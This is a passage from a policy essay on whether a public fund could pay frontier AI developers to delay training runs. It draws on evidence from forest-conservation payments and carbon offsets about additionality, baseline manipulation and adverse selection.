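A public fund that made a separate contract with each developer would carry less legal risk than a payment between rivals. But the cheapest contracts would take effect only if every developer signed, and a court might see that condition as a way for competitors to agree through an intermediary. Congress could remove the doubt by passing an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. An exemption for AI would have to cover the pause without letting developers coordinate their prices, since companies that no longer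 had to compete on new models could otherwise agree to charge more for the old ones.

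## Whether the paid-for run would have happened anyway

Even a lawful and affordable contract could pay a developer for a pause it was going to take anyway. Developers with the least to give up will sign most readily, which economists call *adverse selection*. Programmes that pay for forest conservation have had this problem for two decades, although some have largely avoided it.

### Four developers and one price

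Suppose four developers are each considering their next training run. The first would lose $1 billion because it would have to buy scarce chips at a high price, and the second expects only to break even, so neither will train. The other two would gain $3 billion and $8 billion, and will train unless somebody pays them not to. The fund can't tell which developer is which, so it offers all four the same sum.

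| Offer to each | Who accepts, by gain from training | Total cost | Runs prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | −1 and 0 | $4bn | None |
| $4bn | −1, 0 and 3 | $12bn | One |
| $9bn | All four | $36bn | Two |

The $2 billion offer prevents no runs, because the two of the four developers that sign and keep their word would not have trained anyway. Raising the offer from $4 billion to $9 billion costs another $24 billion and prevents one more run, which was worth only $8 billion to its developer. If the fund knew every developer's plans, it could stop both planned runs for slightly over $11 billion.

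Money that goes to the other two developers isn't always wasted. Chip prices might fall after six months and make the run that would have lost $1 billion profitable, in which case the contract would prevent it. The fund has in effect bought insurance against a change of plan, but insurance against an unlikely run should cost far less than $9 billion.

### Letting sellers choose their contract

A buyer can sometimes do better by offering several contracts and letting each seller's choice reveal its plans. Mason and Plantinga (2013), in *The additionality problem with offsets*, designed such a menu for American landowners. Under each contract, the government pays the landowner per acre of forest and deducts a lump sum.

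In an invented example, Ann and Bob each own 100 acres. Without any payment, Ann would keep 80 acres as forest and Bob would keep 20. Keeping one more acre would cost either of them $5, the next $10, and so on. If the government pays both of them $30 an acre, each keeps six more acres, but it also pays for the 100 acres they would have kept anyway. It could instead offer them a choice between $50 an acre minus a fixed $3,625, and $10 an acre minus a fixed $205.

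| | $30 an acre for both | Menu of two contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's forest | 86 acres | 90 acres |
| Paid to Ann | $2,580 | $875 |
| Bob's forest | 26 acres | 22 acres |
| Paid to Bob | $780 | $15 |
| Extra forest | 12 acres | 12 acres |
| Total paid | $3,360 | $890 |
| Owners' own costs | $210 | $290 |

Bob would turn down the $50 contract because he has too little forest to earn back the deduction. Ann does equally well under either contract, so a deduction one dollar smaller would make her prefer the $50 contract. The government gets the same 12 acres for about a quarter of the money. The owners' costs rise slightly because Ann now does most of the extra conserving, including some that Bob could have done more cheaply.

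Mason and Plantinga found the same pattern in a simulation of the whole United States. The menu added 61 million acres of forest for $5.3 billion less in government spending than a uniform subsidy, and raised landowners' costs by only $110 million.

The government has to know roughly how many landowners of each type there are, though not which type each owner is. Mason (2018), in *Optimal Contracts for Discouraging Deforestation with Risk Averse Agents*, concedes that this assumption may not be innocuous. It is reasonable for forests, because land records cover huge numbers of owners. Presenting the research in *How well can we predict land use?*, Plantinga shows that a statistical model predicted Alabama's total forest area to within 2 percent, but warns of large errors for individual owners. A fund dealing with five AI developers would have to rely on individual predictions, because five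 developers are too few for the errors to average out.

The menu also works only if owners can vary how much they conserve. A developer either starts a training run or doesn't, so if several contracts pay for not starting it, a developer with no intention of training will choose the one that pays most. A fund could instead pay for each unit of compute that a developer keeps out of training. It would then need to know how much compute developers would normally use for training, and a developer could still shift work from large runs into small experiments.

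A seller who accepts a low price may still be giving something up. Mason's landowners face uncertain returns from clearing their forest, and the more cautious ones will accept less than the average return in exchange for certainty. Similarly, a training run that is equally likely to earn $9 billion or $1 billion is worth $5 billion on average, but a cautious company that was going to attempt it might accept $4 billion not to.

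### Auctions and all-or-nothing contracts

Competition between sellers lowers the price but doesn't reveal who would have acted anyway. In the US Conservation Reserve Program, farmers bid at auction for payments to take cropland out of production. In *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, the economists Karl Aspelund and Anna Russo compared farmers who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Because the two groups were otherwise similar, the losers' fields showed what the winners would probably have done without the money. About three out of four narrow winners would have left the land uncropped anyway.

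Aspelund and Russo suggest that the government should score each bid partly on how much the payment would probably change the farmer's behaviour, judging from the characteristics of the land. An AI fund could likewise favour developers that already had the chips, electricity and staff for a large training run. It would pay more per contract, because those developers would give up the most by not training, but more of its contracts would prevent a run.

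Sellers can also be selective about what they offer. A landowner who can choose which plots to enrol will enrol the forest she meant to keep and clear the rest. *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (2024), by Santiago Izquierdo-Tort, Seema Jayachandran and Santiago Saavedra, reports a trial of one remedy in Mexico. The trial randomly assigned landowners either a standard contract or one that covered all of their forest. Fewer landowners complied with the stricter contract, but it reduced deforestation by more and prevented about four times as much per dollar.

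If an AI contract covered only one named project, a developer could be paid to cancel a project it had already decided to drop, then use the chips for another. That is a reason to cover all large training runs, as the invented $2 billion contract does. But covering all of them wouldn't screen out a developer that had no large run planned.

### A lottery among Ugandan villages

The most reliable way to find out what people would have done without a payment is to offer it at random. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in western Uganda that used public lotteries to choose 60 of 121 villages. For two years, forest owners in those villages could earn $28 per hectare a year by not clearing trees. Owners who joined had to enrol all their primary forest, and monitors made spot checks. The other 61 villages served as the comparison.

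Only 32 percent of eligible owners enrolled. Even so, satellite images from about a year and a half into the programme showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2 percent in the villages with payments and 9.1 percent in the others. The researchers estimated that delaying the carbon emissions was worth 2.4 times what the programme cost.

The payments therefore prevented about half of the clearing. If the owners who stayed out of the programme didn't change their behaviour, those who enrolled must have accounted for at least half of the clearing expected without the payments, so the programme can't have attracted only people who were going to leave their trees alone. Those who enrolled may have owned more forest than their neighbours or been more willing to cut it. These are central estimates, and the true effect could be smaller or larger.

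Most of the forest the programme paid for would have survived the two years anyway, since about 91 percent of the tree cover survived in villages without payments. The programme was still worthwhile because enrolling a hectare cost so little compared with the damage from clearing one. An AI fund could also tolerate low additionality if it valued the delay highly enough, but it would have much less room for error when each contract cost billions.

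Frontier developers are more likely than Ugandan forest owners to do what they would be paid not to do. Mason notes that the United States lost about 1.3 million of its roughly 400 million acres of non-federal forest each year between 1982 and 1997. If owners had been paid for every acre, almost all the money would have gone to forest that would have been left standing anyway. By contrast, the leading AI developers release new models several times a year and have committed very large sums to compute, so each is very likely to do a large training run in any 12-month period.

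Additionality could therefore be much higher for a year-long AI contract than for most forest payments, but it would be lower for a short contract. If a developer starts a large run every six months and the fund pays it to wait for two months at a random point in the cycle, the chance that a run would have started in that time is only one in three. The developer can lower that chance further by signing just after starting or finishing a run.

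### What buyers of forest credits got

Forest credit projects aren't assigned to sites at random, so researchers have to construct a comparison afterwards. One common method is a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of places without a project that matched the project area before the project began. Suppose the project area was losing 1 percent of its forest a year, while two unprotected areas were losing 0.8 percent and 1.4 percent. A mix of two-thirds of the first and one-third of the second would also have lost 1 percent a year.

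After the project starts, the unprotected areas lose 0.6 and 1.2 percent a year, and the same mix of them gives 0.8 percent. If the project area now loses 0.5 percent, the project has prevented a loss of 0.3 percent a year. But if its managers had predicted a loss of 2 percent without the project, they could sell credits for preventing 1.5 percent, five times the actual amount.

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 26 project sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. At six sites, they found some evidence that the project had reduced deforestation. Eighteen of the projects had published enough information to check their credits. These projects had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported only 5.5 million, or 6.2 percent.

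*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 52 projects in 12 countries and found larger benefits, particularly in Brazil and Africa. It estimated that 13.2 percent of tradable credits represented real reductions. The projects cover 66 separate areas. According to iDiv, a German research centre that took part, 21 of these had significantly less deforestation than their controls and 11 had more. Eos reports that the project at one site in the Brazilian Amazon cut deforestation by up to 99 percent.

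*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations, including those by West's and Tang's teams, covering 44 projects. It found that 36 of the 44 had reduced deforestation, but that the projects together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported.

| | Sample | Evidence of less deforestation | Share of claims supported |
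|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 26 sites in 6 countries | 6 sites | 6.2% of expected credits |
| Tang and colleagues | 66 areas in 12 countries | 21 areas | 13.2% of tradable credits |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 projects in 6 evaluations | 36 projects, 12 of them significantly | About 9% of avoided deforestation |

The evaluations agree that many projects helped somewhat and that credits greatly overstated how much, but they counted successes differently. West and colleagues counted a site only if its improvement was too large to put down to chance, while the count of 36 includes every project with any estimated improvement. A small improvement at a single site is hard to distinguish from chance. An earlier study by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, which pooled many small plots, found that forest inside projects disappeared at 0.2 percent a year, compared with 0.4 percent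 in similar places outside. West and colleagues estimated effects of about the same size in Peru and Africa, but with fewer observations they couldn't rule out chance.

A few large projects account for much of the exaggeration. Without the nine biggest sellers, claims were about four times too high instead of 10.7 times. The average project also overclaimed about fourfold, but this figure excludes projects that did worse than their controls. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, achieved more than they claimed.

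A fund that pays developers a flat fee still has to tell its donors or taxpayers how much delay their money bought, even though it issues no credits. If it assumed that every signatory would otherwise have trained at full speed, it could overstate that delay as badly as a credit scheme could, even if it did slow some developers down.

### The dispute over the evaluations

Some people in the carbon industry reject these findings. Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that West and colleagues had used global forest maps that miss some of the clearing shown on the projects' own maps. If a map misses clearing in the control areas, the forest there looks safer than it was, and a successful project appears to have achieved little.

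Swinfield and colleagues tested this explanation in 36 project areas. A global map produced by the European Union showed a median forest loss of 0.26 percent a year, while the projects' own maps showed 0.17 percent. The difference disappeared under a narrower definition of deforestation, but the global map did not show less loss than the projects' maps under either definition. The researchers couldn't repeat the test in the areas that projects had used to predict deforestation, because few projects report how much forest those areas lost.

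The test doesn't fully answer the criticism, because West and colleagues used a different global map, which may have distorted some of their results. But that map can't explain why evaluations based on the European map also found that projects had claimed too much.

Critics have also questioned the control areas. Loggers might have wanted a project's forest for reasons that don't appear in any dataset, in which case the controls were never under the same threat. West and colleagues discarded five of their original 31 sites because they couldn't find a good enough match. Swinfield and colleagues had no reliable data on land values, so they instead used travel time to a healthcare facility in 2019, years after most projects had started.

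To check how much this matters, West and colleagues also compared working projects with places that became projects later, which developers had evidently found attractive too, and found no significant effect. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues separately calculated that a hidden difference would have to matter several times as much as the most important measured one to overturn the finding of over-crediting.

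Several participants in the dispute have a stake in the outcome. Everland, which markets credits from forest projects, published a defence of project baselines that Edward Mitchard co-wrote. Verra, which certified the projects and charges fees on the credits it issues, rejected the early evaluations in its own review. On the other side, Swinfield's co-authors helped produce five of the six evaluations they combined, and several of them run an initiative that promotes scientific methods for nature credits. Tang's team produced the remaining evaluation and also found that most credits lacked support.

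Estimates for individual projects remain uncertain, but the criticism doesn't remove the large gap between claims and results. That gap doesn't mean paying for forests failed. Julia Jones, one of Swinfield's co-authors, told the University of Cambridge that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'".

### Why a developer might wait unpaid

An AI developer might postpone a training run because it lacks chips. Its new data centre might be late, or it might need its existing chips to serve customers. An outsider can sometimes detect such a shortage from construction sites and supply contracts. But the fund would still have to judge whether the developer could rent more compute.

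Failed experiments are much harder to see from outside. Disappointing results in small test runs can give a company good reason to delay the full run, and only its own researchers may know that the design isn't ready. The company would then welcome a payment for a delay it already had reason to make.

A developer might also fear what it would create, as Anthropic's unpaid delay suggests. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking companies and show how great the danger would have to be before such companies slowed down without being paid. Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a steady speed *g*. A company paces if it advances at speed *g* and races if it advances at full speed.

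The outcome depends on how a company's profits respond to its own progress (α) and to its rival's (β). In the simplest version, the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety and zero otherwise, and two limits determine what the companies do:

> lower limit = (1 − g) × (α − β)
>
> upper limit = (1 − g) × α

The lower limit on the disaster rate is the extra profit growth that each company gets if both race instead of pacing. If the rate is below this limit, racing is worth the risk and neither company will pace indefinitely. The upper limit is the growth that the leading company gives up by slowing down alone. If the rate is above that limit, the leader would rather slow down even if its rival doesn't, so racing can't last.

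To illustrate how much danger profit-seeking companies might accept, suppose α is 2, β is 1, and profits grow about 2.7-fold a year when both companies race.

| Speed of safety research | Racing prevails if yearly risk is below | Racing can't last if yearly risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |

With slow safety research, the companies would race despite a one in three chance of disaster each year, because they care only about their own lost profits, which are tiny compared with what everyone else would lose. A payment to slow down would therefore be additional even at levels of danger that most people would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that companies would slow down sooner if they also cared about the public.

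Faster safety research lowers both limits because companies then give up less growth by pacing. Funding safety research might therefore lead developers to slow down without being paid to. Patient developers also have more reason to pace themselves when the danger keeps rising as capability gets further ahead of safety.

In the model, payment may still be needed even when the danger is great. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the companies would have to stop for a long time before they could continue safely, and they may prefer to keep racing. Under the values above, with slow safety research, a 70 percent yearly risk and the high discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations, two equally advanced companies would stop only if safety could catch up within about ten weeks. Halving the discount rate would raise that limit to about 20 weeks. A fund asking for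 a year's pause would therefore be paying for something the companies wouldn't do on their own.

Between the two limits, both companies would be better off pacing, but each needs to believe that the other will. A modest payment might be enough to get both to pace, and so might better information. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes cooperation harder, since a company that hides its newest models can build a lead before its rival responds. They suggest outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay. If so, a fund might get more restraint by paying for evaluators than by paying the developers.

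A fund can't use these results to predict what OpenAI or Google will do next month. The companies in the model agree on the danger, and developing AI costs them nothing directly. Real executives disagree widely about the risk, and a fund would have to find out what each one believed.

### Why five companies provide no control group

There are too few frontier developers for an AI fund to copy the forest studies by comparing developers it paid with developers it didn't. Suppose it paid one of five developers, and that developer then trained the least. Even if the payment had no effect, there would be a one in five chance of the paid developer training the least. Researchers usually want that chance to be no more than one in 20.

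A lottery among six developers could only just meet that standard. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six, so if the three paid developers all trained less than the three unpaid ones, the probability of this happening by chance would be one in 20. But the fund would have to leave half the industry training, and a single exception would make the result miss the standard.

Developers also differ too much for one to serve as a comparison for another. Google can pay for training from its advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI have relied heavily on investors. They have different chips, customers and attitudes to risk. No weighted mix of the others would closely resemble any one of them. A developer's own history is a poor guide to what it would have done without payment, because costs and methods change so quickly.

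Even a perfectly matched developer would stop being a fair comparison once the payments began, because the payments could change how many runs it carried out. Suppose two similar developers each plan two large runs next year. The fund pays one to stop, and the other responds by carrying out three. Comparing them suggests that the payment prevented three runs. But the paid developer had planned only two, and the industry total fell by just one. If the unpaid developer instead felt less pressure to compete and carried out only one run, the comparison would suggest that the payment had prevented one run, when the total had fallen by three.

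A fund would therefore have to judge each developer largely on its own records. Evidence that a run was coming would include a budget approved before anyone mentioned payment, chips already installed, and a team already assigned. A plan drawn up after the fund announced its offer would be much weaker evidence.

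## How baselines are set and gamed

Budgets, chips and staff lists may show that a developer meant to train. A fund that pays by the amount of training avoided, or that wants to report what its money achieved, also has to estimate how much the developer would have trained. In carbon markets, such estimates have been wrong because of honest mistakes, because sellers chose whichever permitted method gave the highest figure, and because sellers changed their behaviour to raise it. Better data reduces mistakes and a compulsory method limits sellers' choice, but neither stops a seller from behaving worse to earn more.

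### Honest error

Most forest baselines project past clearing into the future, although clearing depends on crop prices, elections and law enforcement. *Uncertainties in deforestation emission baseline methodologies and implications for carbon markets* (Teo, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared possible forecasting methods and found that in the median region, 68 percent of them had an uncertainty above 15 percent.

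Errors of that size don't cancel out, because adverse selection favours sellers whose baselines are too high.

Forecasters can test a model by fitting it to one decade of forest clearing and comparing its predictions for the next decade with what happened. Verra originally required a match of 40 to 80 percent under two of its methods, depending on the landscape. It later relaxed the rule because high scores are rare in this kind of modelling. In a review of nine projects, the best score was 11.7 percent and three projects scored below 1 percent, yet certifiers accepted all nine. Forecasts with scores this low aren't reliable enough to sell credits on.

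The Suruí project in Brazil made a better forecast, using a properly tested model that drew on Indigenous residents' knowledge. According to West and colleagues, its baseline was the only one of 12 in the Brazilian Amazon whose trend was consistent with later synthetic controls. The project still failed, because illegal miners and ranchers moved in.

### Choosing the favourable method

Most Verra projects set their baselines by one of four permitted methods. In *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) calculated seven alternative baselines for each of four working projects, using those methods and some of their options. On average, a project's highest alternative baseline was more than 14 times its lowest.

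| Project | Lowest alternative (hectares lost) | Highest alternative | Official baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, to 2018 | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
| Peru, to 2017 | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo, to 2020 | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 (estimated) |
| Colombia, to 2020 | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |

Much of the Brazilian gap came from the choice of mapping software. Two of the methods estimate how much forest a wide region will lose, then use a risk map to allocate that loss within the region. Only the loss the map places inside the project counts towards its baseline. Under one of these methods, one mapping algorithm placed 8,713 hectares of loss inside the Brazilian project in its first five years, while another placed 320.

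Managers could also choose which region the historical rate came from. The Congolese project used a region about 650 kilometres away, which was apparently more populated and closer to major markets.

Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were lower than the official ones. Some of the difference arises because the researchers used other forest data, and they don't show that any manager picked a method for the money. But a manager who wanted more credits could often have got them within the rules. Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy* (2024) describes a project in Tanzania whose baseline rose from 21 hectares a year in 2017 to 547 in 2020, although the project area had been losing about 7. Even if satellites had missed four-fifths of the clearing, the 2020 figure would be about 15 times the historical rate.

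Verra released a single replacement method in November 2023. Independent contractors now map the risk across a whole region, and baselines follow the region's historical average instead of a rising forecast. Verra also cut the crediting period from ten years to six, because data becomes less reliable as it ages. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits, approved the new method in November 2024.

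West and colleagues call these changes a substantial improvement, but managers can still choose land they know is less likely to be cleared than the map indicates. A fixed forecast also doesn't account for a new government or a fall in beef prices. The researchers would rather measure clearing in comparison areas afterwards, though this would make a project's income harder to predict. The large evaluations of over-crediting published up to 2026 mostly cover the older methods, so they don't show whether the reform has worked.

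A fund paying for each unit of compute kept out of training would face the same problem of choice. Suppose a developer's largest training runs in four successive years used 1, 4, 8 and 10 units of compute. Each of these rules for forecasting the next year is defensible:

| Forecasting rule | Next year's run (units) |
|---|---|
| Average of the four years | 5.75 |
| Repeat the latest year's growth of 25 percent | 12.5 |
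| Draw a straight line through the four years | 13.5 |
| Repeat the average yearly growth of 115 percent | 21.5 |

At $500 million a unit, the developer would get, for the same decision not to train, $2.9 billion under the lowest forecast and $10.8 billion under the highest. Choosing the rule before seeing any developer's figures would remove some of the temptation to pick one for the payment it produces. But with so few developers, all the negotiators could work out in advance which rule favoured whom.

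### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

Chemical plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, plants in developing countries could earn 11,700 credits for each ton of HFC-23 they burned, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016). The equipment to burn it cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run.

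In an invented example, a plant produces 300 tons of HFC-23 a year. If credits sell for €10 each, burning the gas brings in €35 million. If the managers run the process less efficiently and produce 400 tons, the plant earns another €11.7 million.

Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss showed in 2015 that Russian plants had done something very similar. Two Russian projects began with safeguards against inflated waste, but in June 2011 they dropped them, retroactively from the start of 2010. *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015) reports that waste output jumped to unprecedented levels starting in the second quarter of 2011, mostly because the plants made more waste for each ton of product. A third project, which never had safeguards, burned another greenhouse gas, SF6, which the plant also made for sale. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse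 Gases* reports that waste SF6 there reached 16.9 percent of useful output, up from 2 percent before the plant could earn credits.

Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of all the credits they earned for periods without safeguards. The plants burned the extra gas, so it did little direct harm. The damage came from buyers abroad, who could use the excess credits instead of cutting their own emissions. According to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015), host countries issued 97 percent of the scheme's credits without international supervision.

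The decision to burn the gas was probably additional, since a plant had no other reason to buy an incinerator, but the quantity was inflated. Similarly, a developer might cancel a training run because of a payment and still have exaggerated how large the run would have been.

The scheme for developing countries had stricter rules. For most projects, regulators multiplied a plant's highest past output of refrigerant by its lowest past waste rate, or by 3 percent if that was lower. They also excluded new plants. But they announced the programme in 2003 and used data up to 2004, which gave managers time to raise their figures. There is evidence that some did. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. One plant stopped making refrigerant until it could claim credits again, according to the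 Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked*.

Munnings and colleagues nevertheless concluded that 12 of these projects, 11 in China and one in Mexico, probably had almost no net effect on emissions once buyers had used the credits. Baselines stayed fixed while refrigerant production was expected to grow, so the plants burned a lot of gas without receiving credits for it, which roughly offset the credits they had received but not earned. The result depends on projections of how much the plants would have emitted otherwise, but it shows that a deliberately low baseline can make up for some gaming.

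Strict baselines would be harder for an AI fund to use. The plants accepted them because a credit was worth far more than it cost to earn. A developer that gives up billions of dollars by not training has no such margin, and would turn down a contract that counted only half of its planned run.

### Why the owner keeps the threat alive

Baselines give anyone paid for restraint a reason to look more dangerous than they are. Harstad, who had earlier recommended buying up coal deposits, identified another reason in *The market for conservation and other hostages* (2016), and it applies even when nobody disputes the facts. In the paper, the buyer of a forest wants only to stop the owner from cutting it down. As long as the trees are standing, the buyer already has what it wants and would rather pay later.

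This leads to a standoff. If the owner were sure that the buyer would pay soon, the owner would wait for the money and leave the trees alone, so the buyer wouldn't need to pay. If the buyer were never going to pay, the owner would cut, and the buyer would then wish it had paid. The only stable outcome is one in which neither side can be sure what the other will do. In the 2013 working version of the paper, Harstad calculates the chances in each period. If owning the forest brings the buyer no extra benefit or cost, they are:

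> chance that the buyer pays = C ÷ (P − C) × (1 − δ) ÷ δ
>
> chance that the owner then cuts, if unpaid = (1 − δ) × P ÷ (E − δ × P)

Suppose the owner of a forest would earn $3 million by cutting it down, and a buyer would lose $5 million if it were cut. The forest's price is $4 million, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Each year, there is a 33 percent chance that the buyer pays. If it doesn't, there is a 29 percent chance that the owner cuts. Over time, the forest has a 36 percent chance of being lost, although a sale at $4 million would have left both sides better off.

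Suppose the owner builds a logging road that raises the value of cutting to $3.5 million, and the price stays the same. Waiting is now less attractive to the owner, so the buyer's yearly chance of paying has to rise to 78 percent. The owner has gained by making the threat more serious, but would gain nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer, because any rise in the price comes with a lower chance of selling.

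Harstad's examples include a dispute in the Solomon Islands. Villagers had agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from a conservation group, the Earth Island Institute. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil underground

In 2007, Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, asked other countries for $3.6 billion to leave one block of Yasuní National Park undrilled, an offer Harstad supported. PBS (2013) describes the sum as half the market price of the block's more than 840 million barrels of oil.

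When the plan collapsed, Watts (2013) reported that the trust fund had received only $13 million in deposits. ZComm's *Resource Extraction and the Yasuni National Park* reports another $116 million in pledges. Ecuador Times' *Yasuni initiative raised about $336,77 million* (2013) gives a much higher total, which probably includes non-cash support, but even that was about a tenth of what Correa wanted.

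Correa repeatedly threatened to drill if rich countries didn't pay. His former energy minister, Alberto Acosta, said the offer "came off as a kind of blackmail", in an account republished by the campaign group Amazon Watch. Correa withdrew the offer in August 2013, and production began in 2016.

Harstad's model fits much of this. Donors had little reason to hurry while the oil stayed in the ground, and Correa had to keep threatening to drill to have anything to sell. But Acosta also blamed the government for failing to make the proposal credible. Donors who doubted that Ecuador would keep its word had good reason to withhold money even if they believed the threat.

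In a 2023 referendum, almost 60 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the block. The energy minister had said before the vote that the government might revive the request for payment if drilling was rejected, according to Argus Media. The Constitutional Court allowed a year to close the wells, but ABC News' *Ecuador's citizens voted to stop oil drilling in heart of Amazon* reports that the government asked for at least five years and five months more.

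The block was still producing oil in September 2026, when a blown fuse shut down 161 wells and reduced output by about 25,000 barrels (Silva, 2026, *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*). That month, Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador's Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) described protests by the Waorani, an Indigenous people who live in the area. Foreign donors had declined to pay Ecuador to leave the oil in the ground. If the government had obeyed the vote on time, much of that oil would have stayed there without their money.

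### Baselines for training runs

Outsiders could at least estimate how much oil lay under Yasuní, but a planned training run exists mainly in a company's internal documents. The company can announce a run or double its planned size without spending anything.

Harstad's model suggests that a developer hoping for a payment would gain more by making its next AI model more profitable than by making it sound more frightening. It could sign up customers or build data centres in advance, as the forest owner built a road. It would also have less reason to show restraint for free. If a fund had been open for applications in late 2026, Anthropic might have been less willing to delay its pretraining run without first applying for payment.

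In one respect, competition would make the standoff less likely. A forest owner can wait for a buyer because the timber keeps its value, but a developer that waits may lose customers to its rivals. If waiting a year halved the value of a later sale, the owner in the example would cut at once unless paid, so the buyer would pay immediately. A payer facing a real AI race couldn't put off its decision for long.

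It would still need a baseline, and each of the obvious candidates is open to manipulation.

| Baseline | How a developer could inflate it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth in training compute | Carry out larger runs in the reference years, or count other computing as training | Use only years before anyone proposed the scheme |
| Chip orders | Place orders it can cancel, or describe chips meant for customers as training chips | Count only payments it can't get back |
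| Filed plans | Write down a larger run | Accept only plans with a budget that predates the offer |

Past compute is the hardest baseline to falsify if the reference years are already over. But if a developer's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's calibration, a figure from two years ago is a sixteenth of today's. To correct for this, the fund would have to forecast growth, so it would again have to choose between forecasting rules.

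Chip orders cost money, so they are better evidence of a developer's intentions than a plan is. They are also the most dangerous basis for payment. The Russian plants burned their extra gas, but a developer that bought extra chips to raise its baseline would still have them when the contract ended, and could then do a larger training run than it had intended.

Filed plans are the easiest baseline to inflate. A fund could discourage exaggeration by fining any developer that filed a plan, received no payment and then didn't carry out the training run. But the fine would punish developers for not training, which the fund is meant to encourage.

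Adding up all developers' claims about their planned training runs would catch some exaggeration. In Ukraine, projects earned carbon credits for extracting coal from waste heaps that might otherwise have caught fire. *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* calculated that the projects' claims implied extracting about 24 million tons of coal a year, around 30 percent of what the whole country produced. One auditing firm carried out 99 percent of the verifications without addressing this. A fund could likewise compare the number of AI chips that all the planned runs would need with the number that exist. This would expose an impossible total but wouldn't identify which developer had exaggerated.

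### Paying for everything that is left standing

A payer can avoid baselines altogether by paying for the whole forest, whether or not anyone meant to clear it. Brazil launched a fund on this principle, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, in November 2025, when it hosted the UN climate summit in Belém. The fund is meant to pay tropical countries about $4 a year for each hectare of forest, and to deduct the payment for at least 100 hectares for each hectare they clear. In its simplest form, the formula is:

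> yearly payment = $4 × (hectares standing − 100 × hectares cleared)

A country with 10 million hectares of forest that clears 10,000 of them in a year would receive $36 million instead of $40 million. Its past clearing doesn't enter the calculation, so it gains nothing by predicting heavy clearing or by clearing more before it joins. Only countries that lose no more than 0.5 percent of their forest a year can take part.

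The deduction lets a small payment deter more clearing, because each hectare cleared costs the country $400, a hundred times the basic rate. By the Stern Review's figures, that would be enough to protect forest wanted for poor pasture, but not always forest wanted for soya or oil palm.

But the fund pays mostly for trees that nobody was going to cut. If the country in the example would otherwise have cleared 20,000 hectares, the fund has spent $36 million to save 10,000 of them, or $3,600 per hectare saved. The fund also couldn't calculate that figure without a baseline.

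The fund plans to raise $25 billion from governments and $100 billion from private investors, invest the money in bonds that yield more than the investors are owed, and pay countries from the returns. Paying for a billion hectares would take $4 billion a year, or 3.2 percent of the $125 billion. By the end of the Belém summit, governments had promised about $6.7 billion, roughly a quarter of their intended share, and Norway had attached conditions to its pledge, the largest. If private investors put in four times that sum and the rate of return were the same, the fund could pay for about a quarter of the billion hectares.

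For AI, the equivalent would be to pay the owner of every advanced chip that isn't used for frontier training. Suppose there are 20 million such chips. Five frontier developers own a million each, and banks, cloud companies, universities and governments that would never train a frontier model own the other 15 million. Each developer needs $5 billion to stop training for a year. (All these numbers are invented.)

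The forest fund's deduction wouldn't make it cheap to deter training. A country clears only a small fraction of its forest each year, so it still has a large payment left to lose. A developer uses much of its compute for training, and the most it can lose is the whole payment. At $50 a chip, a developer with a million chips would receive $50 million for not training, and it would give that up for a training run worth billions. To deter it, the fund would have to pay $5,000 a chip.

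At that rate the fund would spend $100 billion a year, including $75 billion on owners who would never have trained. Paying only the five developers would cost $25 billion. Even if they doubled their price by exaggerating their plans, the total would be $50 billion, half of what the fund would spend without a baseline.

Paying for every chip would also reward people for buying more, which would attract new claimants. If a chip cost $30,000, the payment would cover its price in six years. The fund could refuse to pay for chips bought after a certain date, but their owners would then be free to train on them. It could also exclude owners who seemed unlikely to train, but it would have to judge what each owner would have done without the money.

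## Whether other developers train instead

Even if a fund pays the right developer and estimates its plans correctly, another company may train the model instead. Economists have studied this problem, called leakage, in forestry for decades. Their estimates range from almost nothing to more than 90 percent of what a programme protects.

### Moving the activity or meeting the demand

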